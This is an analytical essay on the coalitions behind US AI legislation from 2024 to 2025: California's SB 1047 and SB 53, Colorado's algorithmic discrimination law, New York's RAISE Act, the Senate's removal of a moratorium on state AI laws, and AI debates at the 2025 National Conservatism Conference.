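In August, Wiener softened the bill again to meet objections from the AI company Anthropic and others. The new version required developers to take reasonable care, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. It also dropped the threat of perjury charges and the planned state agency for frontier models.

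A lender's model that rejected thousands of qualified Black applicants would not have caused a critical harm under any of these versions. The June version forbade unlawful discrimination only in the prices and access that developers and cloud companies offered their customers.

### Who supported it

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, usually by helping to draft it and lobbying for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The first, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The second, a youth group called Encode Justice, began in 2020 with a typical fairness cause, opposing a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk scores. The third, Economic Security California Action, was mainly interested in the power of large companies.

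The third sponsor was concerned much more with competition than with extinction. It told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both computing power and large models, which put start-ups at a disadvantage. The bill addressed this by requiring public price lists and planning CalCompute, a state-run computing cluster for researchers and smaller companies. Economic Security California Action (2024) praised the bill for providing for public benefit as well as requiring tests. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 1047, liked CalCompute. Safety advocates had in effect gained a partner by including some of its programme in their bill, which is more than a single-issue campaign normally has to do.

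Nathan Calvin, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone. Stix and Maas had recommended this sort of agreement, in which groups back the same law for different reasons.

At first, few organisations from outside the safety movement and the technology industry took up the offer. The Senate committee's April list has 41 supporters, including the sponsors. Many are safety organisations, such as Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute and student groups at Harvard and MIT, and many others are small technology companies. The only union on the list is the Iron Workers' district council. By June, the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation had joined.

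Most of the famous supporters endorsed the bill in September, when it was already awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published letters from SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, and from two women's groups, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) reported another letter, signed by more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers. By the end of the month, the sponsors counted 180 artists, over 70 academics, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and several more unions as supporters.

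The actors are the most interesting of these allies because they had already got what they wanted. AI threatens performers with digital replicas and fake pornography, and Newsom had just signed two bills on replicas. SB 1047 did nothing about either problem, as The Verge Today points out, yet the union's leaders continued to lobby for it. Safety advocates often worry that a partner will leave once it has what it wants, but the union stayed. This was a weak test of its loyalty, though, because a letter in September takes a union little effort and nobody had offered the actors a better deal for dropping the bill.

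The technology industry was divided over the bill, with more opponents than supporters. Elon Musk supported it even though it might have applied to his own AI company, xAI. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) also lists Anthropic as a supporter, though the bill's sponsors said only that Anthropic thought it "good on balance". Meta and Google opposed it, as did the investment firm Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders, who warned in a joint letter that vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The 2024 LessWrong post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged the company to say whether it would support an identical federal law.

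The number of opponents registered with the committees also grew. The Senate list in April had nine, all trade associations. The Assembly list in June had 19, plus two that would oppose the bill unless it was amended. It included groups as remote from frontier AI as the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply roadwork barriers. CalChamber's network explains this breadth better than any interest these groups had in the bill.

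The most damaging opposition probably came from Wiener's own party. In August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, wrote a letter opposing the bill, and CalChamber (2024) publicised the letter. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

### Where fairness-and-bias advocates stood

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the civil rights organisation NAACP and the Electronic Privacy Information Center were neither on the June list nor among the opponents. All three have campaigned against discriminatory or intrusive software. Among similar groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Oakland Privacy, which works against surveillance, came closest to taking a position. Both registered as "support if amended", which gives a bill's author a reason to negotiate without committing the group to anything.

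Some civil rights groups backed SB 1047, including NOW and the Latino Community Foundation. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, gathered over 7,000 signatures for it. Signatories of a joint letter published by the voice actors' association NAVA (2024) asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill to make developers disclose their training data. Fairness researchers had demanded this disclosure in their reply to the 2023 pause letter. The groups missing from the bill's supporters were mostly those that specialise in algorithmic harm, whose support would have most influenced other fairness advocates.

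Some may have stayed silent because they disliked the safety movement. But many were also busy with AB 2930, a discrimination bill that California legislators were considering in the same session. It would have required companies that use automated tools for important decisions to assess those tools every year and notify the people affected. A predecessor, AB 331, had died in an appropriations committee the year before. An organisation with only two lobbyists in Sacramento would naturally assign them to the bill it had been waiting for.

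Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote both discrimination bills, also chaired the Assembly's privacy committee. Her committee could have let SB 1047 languish, but it made outside audits compulsory, closed a loophole that would have let a developer escape its duties by copying its own model, and described the bill's demands as the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows that she later voted for the bill on the Assembly floor. So the most valuable help from the fairness side may have come from a legislator and her staff rather than from any advocacy group. Her support for the bill also shows that working on discrimination didn't prevent her from taking loss of control seriously.

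Some people did object to the bill because they cared more about present dangers. A critic quoted by Fortune (2024) wanted to talk about autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scammers who clone a relative's voice. Lofgren complained that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones such as discrimination. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, had a different objection. He agreed with the aim of holding developers to account, but thought the drafting overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers, who lack a large company's resources. Wiener could have met Jernite's objection with an amendment, but meeting Lofgren's would have required a different bill.

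### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Los Angeles Times reported 41 to 9 in the Assembly on the day of the vote, probably because members there can add their votes late. At least two Assembly Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted yes. But the bill was losing its bipartisan support. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May, and nine senators opposed the final one, about as many as there were Republicans in the chamber.

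Newsom vetoed it on September 29. According to The Hill, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The bill might therefore cover a large chatbot that writes poems but not a small program that decides on medical treatment.

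The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. Wiener noted that the governor criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had offered none of this advice while the bill could still be amended. The sponsors blamed the technology industry's money for the veto. But California is home to 32 of the 50 AI companies on a Forbes list, a figure the sponsors cited in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), and the governor would have been aware of the industry's presence in the state without any lobbying.

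Newsom's second complaint is close to the view of fairness advocates, who want rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, and care little how much computing power went into the software. CalChamber had also objected that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Covering such uses as well might not have saved the bill. Business groups, including at least some that had said they preferred regulating uses, also opposed AB 2930, which regulated only high-risk applications. That bill died at the end of August without reaching Newsom.

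A letter from the ACLU could not have changed the outcome in the legislature, where SB 1047 had votes to spare. By then only Newsom's decision mattered, and he had already ignored unions, film stars, two Turing Award winners and a poll in which, according to the sponsors, 77 percent of Californian voters backed the bill. One more endorsement might have moved him, but there is little reason to think so. The fairness groups might have helped more in the spring, when they could have changed what the bill covered and given Democrats such as Lofgren one less reason to oppose it.

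### Colorado's law, from passage to replacement

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 in May 2024, with far less public controversy. Its main sponsors were three Democrats: Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, who later ran for Congress. They borrowed much of the text from a Connecticut bill by state senator James Maroney, who had been working with legislators from many states on a common approach. Maroney's bill failed that year after Connecticut's governor threatened a veto.

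The law applied to "high-risk" systems, regardless of computing power. These were systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers of these systems and the companies using them, called deployers, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

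Under Colorado's law, if a hospital in Denver used software to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the developer would have to tell the hospital how it had tested the software and what risks of discrimination it knew about. The hospital would have to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's effects every year and tell applicants that it was using one. A rejected applicant could learn the reasons, correct errors in her data and appeal, with a human reviewing the decision where feasible. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, so the applicant could not sue under it if the hospital broke it.

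Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but objected to parts of it. He said that anti-discrimination laws generally forbid intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent, and he urged the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. In 2025, consumer, labour and civil liberties groups resisted attempts to weaken it. The two sides could not agree on a rewrite, and in a special session that August legislators postponed the law to June 30, 2026.

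Safety groups played no visible part in Colorado. The law did not address the dangers they cared about, and the state has few frontier developers. Their absence isn't evidence of hostility, just as the ACLU's absence in California wasn't. Still, fairness advocates could reasonably ask what safety advocates had done for them, and they would see no help in Colorado.

Opponents of the Colorado law became more powerful after 2024. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled it out, and in 2026 both xAI and the Justice Department went to court against it. Musk had thus supported a California bill on catastrophic risk and, through his company, fought a Colorado law on discrimination. These positions are consistent if he considers catastrophic risk a danger and the discrimination law an intrusion, but they suggest that support for one kind of AI law may not carry over much to the other.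 On May 14, 2026, before the postponed law could take effect, Polis signed a replacement that kept duties to give notice and dropped others.

Each movement got a bill through a Democratic legislature without needing the other, but neither got the law it had asked for. The two cases can't establish much more than that. Nobody tried a joint bill, which might have attracted supporters from both camps or opponents from both. The states also differ in ways unrelated to coalitions. Newsom governed the home of the AI industry and had national ambitions, while Polis signed a law he had doubts about and spent two years trying to change it. Because both legislatures had large Democratic majorities, the outcomes are a poor guide to a U.S. Senate in which safety advocates need Republicans.

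### The successors in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. Their report, in June 2025, favoured transparency over detailed rules, and Wiener rebuilt his proposal along those lines as SB 53. The bill requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. It does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Developers must describe their precautions truthfully, but no official decides whether the precautions are good enough.

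Much of the coalition stayed the same for SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (California Legislature, 2025). In July, supporters included TechEquity Action, which works on the effects of technology on workers and tenants, and Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SEIU also supported the bill. Anthropic now openly supported it, while OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet repeated that such rules should be federal, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The new supporters TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media are concerned with present harms, which makes SB 53 the better example of cooperation between safety and fairness advocates,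 even though the bill still did not address discrimination.

Wiener also brought the governor in earlier. Encode told CalMatters that Newsom's office had helped to shape the final amendments, which weakened the bill considerably. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and made risk assessments confidential for models that companies use only internally. The bill itself also preempted local rules on frontier models.

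The Senate had approved SB 53 in May 2025 by 37 votes to none, with Republicans such as Shannon Grove and the minority leader, Brian Jones, in favour. The bill then covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, which makes the vote less impressive. The Assembly passed the fuller version in September by 45 to 7, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 was weaker than the vetoed bill, had a broader coalition and involved the governor's office more, so nobody can say how much the new allies contributed. The amendments seem to have mattered more, because Newsom's office helped to write them.

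New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, kept it closer to SB 1047. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The technology industry pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or rewrite the bill.

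In the best-known late appeal for the RAISE Act, more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they blamed on technology, wrote to Hochul in December and asked her to sign the bill unchanged. Most child-safety advocates had stayed out of the argument over SB 1047 a year earlier, but they were now willing to use their considerable moral authority to support a bill about frontier developers. Hochul signed the act that month, but only after the legislature's leaders had agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on dangerous releases and reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

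## November 2024 to July 2025: approaches to conservatives and the defeat of the moratorium

In November 2024, Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. AI safety advocates knew few Republicans, and hardly any of the advocates were conservative. Earlier that year, AE Studio, a software company that also works on the control problem, usually called alignment, had surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists. Fewer than 2 percent of respondents described themselves as conservative.

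### A conservative case for alignment

AE Studio published *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) just after the election. Its staff had spent months presenting AI risk to Republican lawmakers in case Trump won, and they wanted other safety advocates to do the same. They argued that preventing human extinction is conservative in the most basic sense, because conservatives want to preserve what earlier generations built. But much of their case was about national security. They said an AI system nobody controls would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese system would, so the United States has to lead in safety as well as capability.

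AE Studio said this went better than it had expected. Its staff told representatives of the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers how little anyone knows about how AI models work internally, then described security weaknesses at the leading laboratories and Chinese theft of American technology. Their listeners soon suggested remedies themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute or preparations at the Pentagon. Lawmakers also liked the idea of a research programme on alignment as large as the Manhattan Project.

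This is encouraging but weak evidence. AE Studio named none of the lawmakers, and an aide's alarm in a meeting doesn't show how a lawmaker would vote. The company also acknowledged that it does the kind of unconventional alignment research it wanted the government to fund. Its case was easier to make because it asked for little that Republicans would dislike. It told them that alignment didn't require slowing AI down, and predicted that the new government wouldn't tolerate safety measures that made AI much less capable. Advocates who want to halt frontier AI can't make the same case unless they drop that demand.

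AE Studio was also approaching different conservatives from those who mattered most the following summer. It placed some hope in Musk's influence on Trump and thought even Andreessen might fund alignment research. Populists such as Bannon regarded both men as adversaries. Musk soon fell out with the administration. Competition with China, which AE Studio had used as an argument for safety research, became a leading argument for overriding state AI laws.

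Religious conservatives separately approached the White House. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 to urge caution about AI. But they didn't want AI development to slow down, and asked for it to accelerate "responsibly".

AE Studio's most practical advice was to send genuine conservatives to talk to Republicans, instead of people pretending to be conservative. Some safety groups were already doing this. The Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist, Jason Van Beek, had worked on the 2004 Senate campaign of John Thune, who was now the majority leader, and then spent two decades as a senior Senate aide. Brendan Steinhauser, who had run campaigns for the Tea Party group FreedomWorks, became head of a new nonprofit, the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Digitpatrox (2025), its staff included people who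 had worked in the Biden administration and in the office of the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson. The Alliance opened only in July 2025, too late to affect the first big fight in Congress. Two other groups that described themselves as bipartisan, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the AI Policy Network, were already working in Washington.

### From a think tank to the budget bill

The fight was over a moratorium on state AI rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed such a "learning period" in May 2024. According to R Street's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, he drew on a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* adds that SB 1047 was probably a major inspiration for the wider campaign. When the Trump administration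 invited comments on its AI plans in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked it to override state laws.

Most of them also wanted some kind of national framework. Congress had replaced state rules with national ones before, as it did for trucking in 1994, but it had almost never overridden state laws without putting something in their place. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House, had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

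Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, nevertheless added such a clause to the budget bill in May, in a part about new computer systems for the Commerce Department. His committee approved it on May 14, and the House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote. The ban covered laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. It threatened Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and any successor to SB 1047, so both safety advocates and fairness-and-bias advocates stood to lose from it.

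In the Senate, the clause had to satisfy the Byrd rule. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, published a new version on June 5 that required states to observe the moratorium if they wanted a share of $500 million in new grants for broadband internet. Van Beek had assumed that no such clause could satisfy the Byrd rule, and he was shocked when the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on these questions, accepted it.

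She reopened the matter a few days later, and Cruz's side revised the text. A state that took none of the new money would now be safe, but one that took any would also risk its share of an older $42.5 billion broadband fund. This made the offer most tempting and most dangerous for poor rural states, which many Republican senators represent. Obsolete compares Montana, whose share of the older fund equalled 22 percent of its state budget, with New York, whose share equalled 0.3 percent.

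### The opponents and their reasons

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia and one of Trump's best-known supporters, had voted for the House bill. On June 3 she admitted she hadn't known it contained the moratorium, and threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause still in it. The bill had passed by one vote, so her threat was serious. She objected mainly that the clause violated states' rights, but she also said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that she would not vote for "the development of skynet".

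Hawley was one of the first senators to demand the clause's removal, according to ARI's Chris MacKenzie. In late June, he joined Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Rand Paul of Kentucky in a letter asking Thune to remove it. A consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that Republican critics fell into two groups: those who, like Hawley, disliked special treatment for big technology companies, and those who cared about states' powers.

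Blackburn had more specific reasons. She wanted to protect children, as well as musicians and other artists, whose voices and likenesses a Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reports that on June 18, Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, held a press briefing with their states' attorneys general.

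State officials opposed the moratorium because it threatened their own laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that 40 attorneys general were against it. They warned that it would cancel laws against sexual deepfakes, phone scams and software that helps landlords fix rents. After the House vote, 130 Republican state legislators, 129 Democrats and one independent signed a letter to the Senate. On June 27, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, but praised the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to her U.S. senators because Texas had just passed a law to protect children from AI and its legislature would not meet again for two years.

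Advocacy groups organised in two overlapping coalitions. Demand Progress, a left-leaning technology policy group, led more than 140 organisations in a letter to the House on May 19. Signatories of its later letter to the Senate, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. ARI and Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047, also signed. The signatories listed unfair hiring and housing decisions alongside help with building biological weapons among their concerns about AI, and admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the bill.

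Stix and Maas had proposed agreements of this kind, and Gebru's institute would have seemed unlikely to join one after the quarrels of 2023. Signing a letter with so many others required very little trust, because nobody had to negotiate what the law should be. But the letter shows that some of the movement's harshest critics would sign alongside safety groups when laws they supported were in danger.

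The second coalition focused on child safety. Common Sense Media, Encode and two other youth and child-safety groups led 77 organisations in a letter on May 21, according to Common Sense Media (2025). Later letters attracted groups further to the right. Signatories of the June 30 letter included the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies and Center for Arizona Policy, the NAACP, the Future of Life Institute, and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. Child safety united religious conservatives and civil rights groups much more easily than concerns about either fairness or extinction would have.

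Opponents also believed the public was on their side. By June 17, ARI, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and others had collected over 60,000 signatures for a petition to the Senate. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network later said that roughly 70 percent of Republicans and Democrats are "not excited" about AI. Senators had more reason to believe their own governors than these figures, because neither figure measures support for the moratorium. The petition's signers were self-selected, and people who aren't excited about AI may still prefer one national rule to fifty different ones. Steinhauser admitted that polling on the subject was at an early stage, with only two polls so far, both by one conservative organisation.

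### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed that she would support the moratorium and he would cut it from ten years to five and exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses. The exemptions covered her causes but not those of safety advocates. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that month, and if the state had accepted the new money, it could not have enforced the act for five years.

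Blackburn was the Republican most active against the moratorium, but she had been willing to settle without any protection for laws on catastrophic risk. She had never promised to defend those laws. Safety advocates had been relying on a senator with a different goal, and Cruz seemed to have found a way to satisfy her without protecting the laws they cared about.

The deal failed because the exempt laws would survive only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Since a law that restricts AI chatbots for children burdens AI on purpose, companies could have challenged nearly all of the laws that Blackburn thought she had saved. Cantwell warned that this test could affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. On June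 30, ARI, Encode, Common Sense Media and more than 100 other groups made the same objection in their letter to the Senate.

Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist with access to Trump's circle, had reached the same conclusion. Nguyen reconstructs the next 20 hours in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At 8 on Monday morning, Davis called Bannon and asked for the first hour of his programme, *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled because Blackburn was satisfied. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original, and the two spent the day attacking it as "AI amnesty" and asking viewers to call their senators. Davis claims that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also called Blackburn and promised that his audience would support her if she withdrew.

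At about 6 p.m., Bannon announced on air that she would. She confirmed it two hours later, saying the text could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By 9 p.m. she had filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole clause.

People disagree about what changed Blackburn's mind. Bannon and Davis credit their campaign, and Van Beek told Nguyen that their account was basically accurate. Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, attributes her reversal to the letter about the "undue burden" test and to Cruz's refusal to remove that language. Everyone except perhaps the columnist had an interest in the story they told, but the accounts are compatible. The letter could have given Blackburn a reason to leave the deal while Bannon made leaving politically safer, and she may have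 needed both, since she had been content with the deal on Sunday.

### How close the moratorium came

Republicans held 53 Senate seats. With Blackburn, Hawley and Paul on the Democrats' side, the Senate was split 50 to 50, and a tie would have defeated the amendment unless Vice President Vance voted for it. Then Susan Collins of Maine, one of the most moderate Republicans, backed the amendment, giving it 51 votes. Cruz still hoped to save the moratorium. Its supporters were waiting for Trump, who had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend, to endorse it publicly and persuade his party to support it. He was rumoured to be planning an endorsement at 1 a.m., but no statement came. At about 4 a.m. on July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Cruz voted against his own proposal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

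The count made the moratorium look far less popular than it had been the day before. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, said Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite their senators before the final vote on the budget. He called the result "a really close win for opponents". Zvi quotes this explanation in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* and accepts it, though he usually disagrees with Chilson. Chilson had a motive to say his side nearly won, but the earlier count of 50 to 50 supports his claim.

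The true margin is unknown. Woolf counts Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels, and Obsolete reports that Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had doubts, so opponents may have had a few votes to spare by midnight. Early on Monday, however, the compromise had seemed likely to pass, and it might well have passed if Cruz had removed a few words about burdens or Trump had posted in its favour.

Conservatives cast the deciding votes, but most of them were not national conservatives. Hawley is one, but Paul is a libertarian, Collins is a moderate, and Blackburn is mainly a campaigner for child safety. Fairness-and-bias advocates had less chance to change the result, because the Democrats were already united against a clause in Trump's budget. Safety groups helped organise the letters and spread the analysis of the loophole, but they had no senators of their own.

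Concern about extinction did not decide the matter either. In the last days of the fight, Republican opponents talked mostly about children, artists, copyright, and bias against conservatives. Zvi overstates the case, though, when he observes that hardly anyone except the podcaster Joe Rogan voiced concern about extinction. Greene had mentioned Skynet, and Bannon had spent part of June warning his audience about AI that improves itself beyond control, as Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) describes.

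These different reasons did no harm while everyone wanted to delete the same clause, but they would matter more in drafting a law. Blackburn said that states needed to keep their powers until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act", so she would accept Congress overriding state laws in exchange for the right federal bill on children and privacy. The governors wanted Congress to leave their laws alone. Many of the groups in the Demand Progress coalition wanted protection against discrimination, and Paxton wanted only limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce. No one had proposed a law that all of them would support.

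Blackburn's reversal may also have hurt her own legislation. According to the IAPP column, leaders of both commerce committees were angry with her, and the Kids Online Safety Act and her other bills had become much less likely to advance. A senator who expects similar consequences may hesitate to break another deal for a coalition that can't get her own bills passed.

The fight may have helped safety advocates in New York. Supporters of the RAISE Act had feared that the state's two Democratic senators, Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, would press Hochul to veto it, much as Pelosi had opposed SB 1047. Neither took a position, and the consultant quoted by Obsolete thought the moratorium had made opposition to AI rules too awkward for national Democrats. This is one anonymous consultant's opinion, but it suggests that the industry lost some Democratic help by attaching its request to Trump's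 budget.

### Whether the tech right left early

Leicht explains the defeat differently. He argues that the tech right has money and expertise but few voters, so it does best on subjects the public ignores. In his view, it "ducked out early" once the moratorium became prominent and looked likely to lose, avoiding a longer conflict with the rest of the Republican coalition. If he is right, safety advocates could beat the tech right on other bills simply by drawing enough attention to them.

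The events of June don't fit this well. Sacks and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, publicly supported the moratorium. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports Davis's claim that both put significant pressure on Trump. American Edge, a lobbying group with tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told reporters that it was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. WORLD's *A fundamental split among Trump supporters* recounts that representatives of the tech right complained angrily on social media after the vote.

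Leicht may still be right about the end of the fight. The tech right never got Trump to endorse the moratorium in public. After the Senate voted, the White House responded to a question addressed to Sacks by saying that the president fully supported the bill without it. Sacks and his allies may have decided not to ask Trump for more, or they may have asked and failed. Davis claims credit for persuading Trump's staff to keep Trump out of the fight. Either way, Sacks and his allies gave up only after they had lost the votes, and Guthrie soon said that the moratorium idea wasn't going anywhere.

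## September 2025: the National Conservatism Conference and the case for allying with the right

Two months after the Senate removed the moratorium, the fifth National Conservatism Conference met at a hotel in Washington. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) reports that discussions of technology at earlier conferences were mostly about censorship, economic concentration and American culture. In 2025 speakers turned to AI. Tina Nguyen, the reporter who reconstructed the moratorium's defeat, also covered the conference. In an article excerpted by the Institute for Family Studies, she wrote that nearly half the panels were explicitly about technology and that almost every speaker distrusted the industry. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, spoke at the conference to recruit allies for AI safety.

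### What the speakers objected to

Hawley gave one of the most detailed speeches. In his prepared remarks, he compared Silicon Valley's leaders to Gilgamesh, the mythical king who searched for a plant that would save him from death. He traced their outlook to Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who wrote in 1957 that humanity would use science to transcend itself. Hawley thought this project could serve only an elite, because farmers and construction workers live by the physical labour that transhumanists hope to leave behind. He expected self-driving vehicles to put 3.5 million truck drivers out of work, and repeated a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

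He therefore wanted to reserve most jobs for people, so that only humans could drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He also wanted to require companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. Americans would have property rights in their data and could sue AI companies that used it. Chatbots would have to meet technical standards that protect minors, and states would stay free to pass their own laws until Congress acted.

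Hawley also demanded that the government inspect all frontier AI systems, which many safety advocates want too. But he wanted inspections to reveal what "the tech titans plan to build and deploy", and he never mentioned extinction or losing control of AI. A press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), includes passages about workers, elites and children but not the demand for inspections.

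Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, attacked the government's main argument for developing AI quickly, that America must beat China and grow its economy. He said this would require Americans to give up everything else, including "a happier future for your children and grandchildren". He also proposed that the right join forces with labour unions, because they have long experience of confronting new technology. Conservatives would once have rejected this idea, but Hawley was soon seeking union support himself. In June 2026 he attacked AI companies at the convention of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). The House had just passed his bill to stop employers from dragging out contract talks with unions.

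Bovard opened the conference by saying that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative". The Argument reports that she also compared the tech right to the serpent in the Garden of Eden, but moments later said she wanted "tech bros" and AI engineers in the conservative coalition because "Politics is about addition".

Shyam Sankar of Palantir defended the AI industry in a speech arguing that technology founders were as heroic as America's Founding Fathers. Miller then told him that the industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He called the industry's people secular globalists who wanted mass unemployment and "UBI-based communism" (UBI is universal basic income, a government payment to everyone).

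Sankar calmly agreed that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. But he thought AI itself was an American tool that would help enterprising people and promote the country's values, and he saw no reason it had to lead to transhumanism. A conservative who accepts this reply can despise the AGI believers and still welcome Palantir's products. The reply is bad for safety advocates, though, because anyone who regards superintelligence as a substitute religion has little reason to fear it.

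Bannon gave the closing remarks. He conceded that AI could have "tremendous upsides" but called it "a bottomless pit" with a downside that nobody understands. He doubted that people in Silicon Valley were loyal to the United States and didn't want them to make decisions for Americans. The crowd applauded. Among the speakers Nguyen quotes, Bannon came closest after Miller to describing a catastrophic risk, though he seemed at least as worried about who would be in charge.

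### Miller's talk

Hours before he challenged Sankar, Miller had spoken on a panel about "AI and the American Soul". The following week he posted the text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). He introduced himself as a conservative and a parent who had followed AI for 35 years, and argued that artificial superintelligence, which he defined as AI vastly smarter than all the humans who have ever lived, would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

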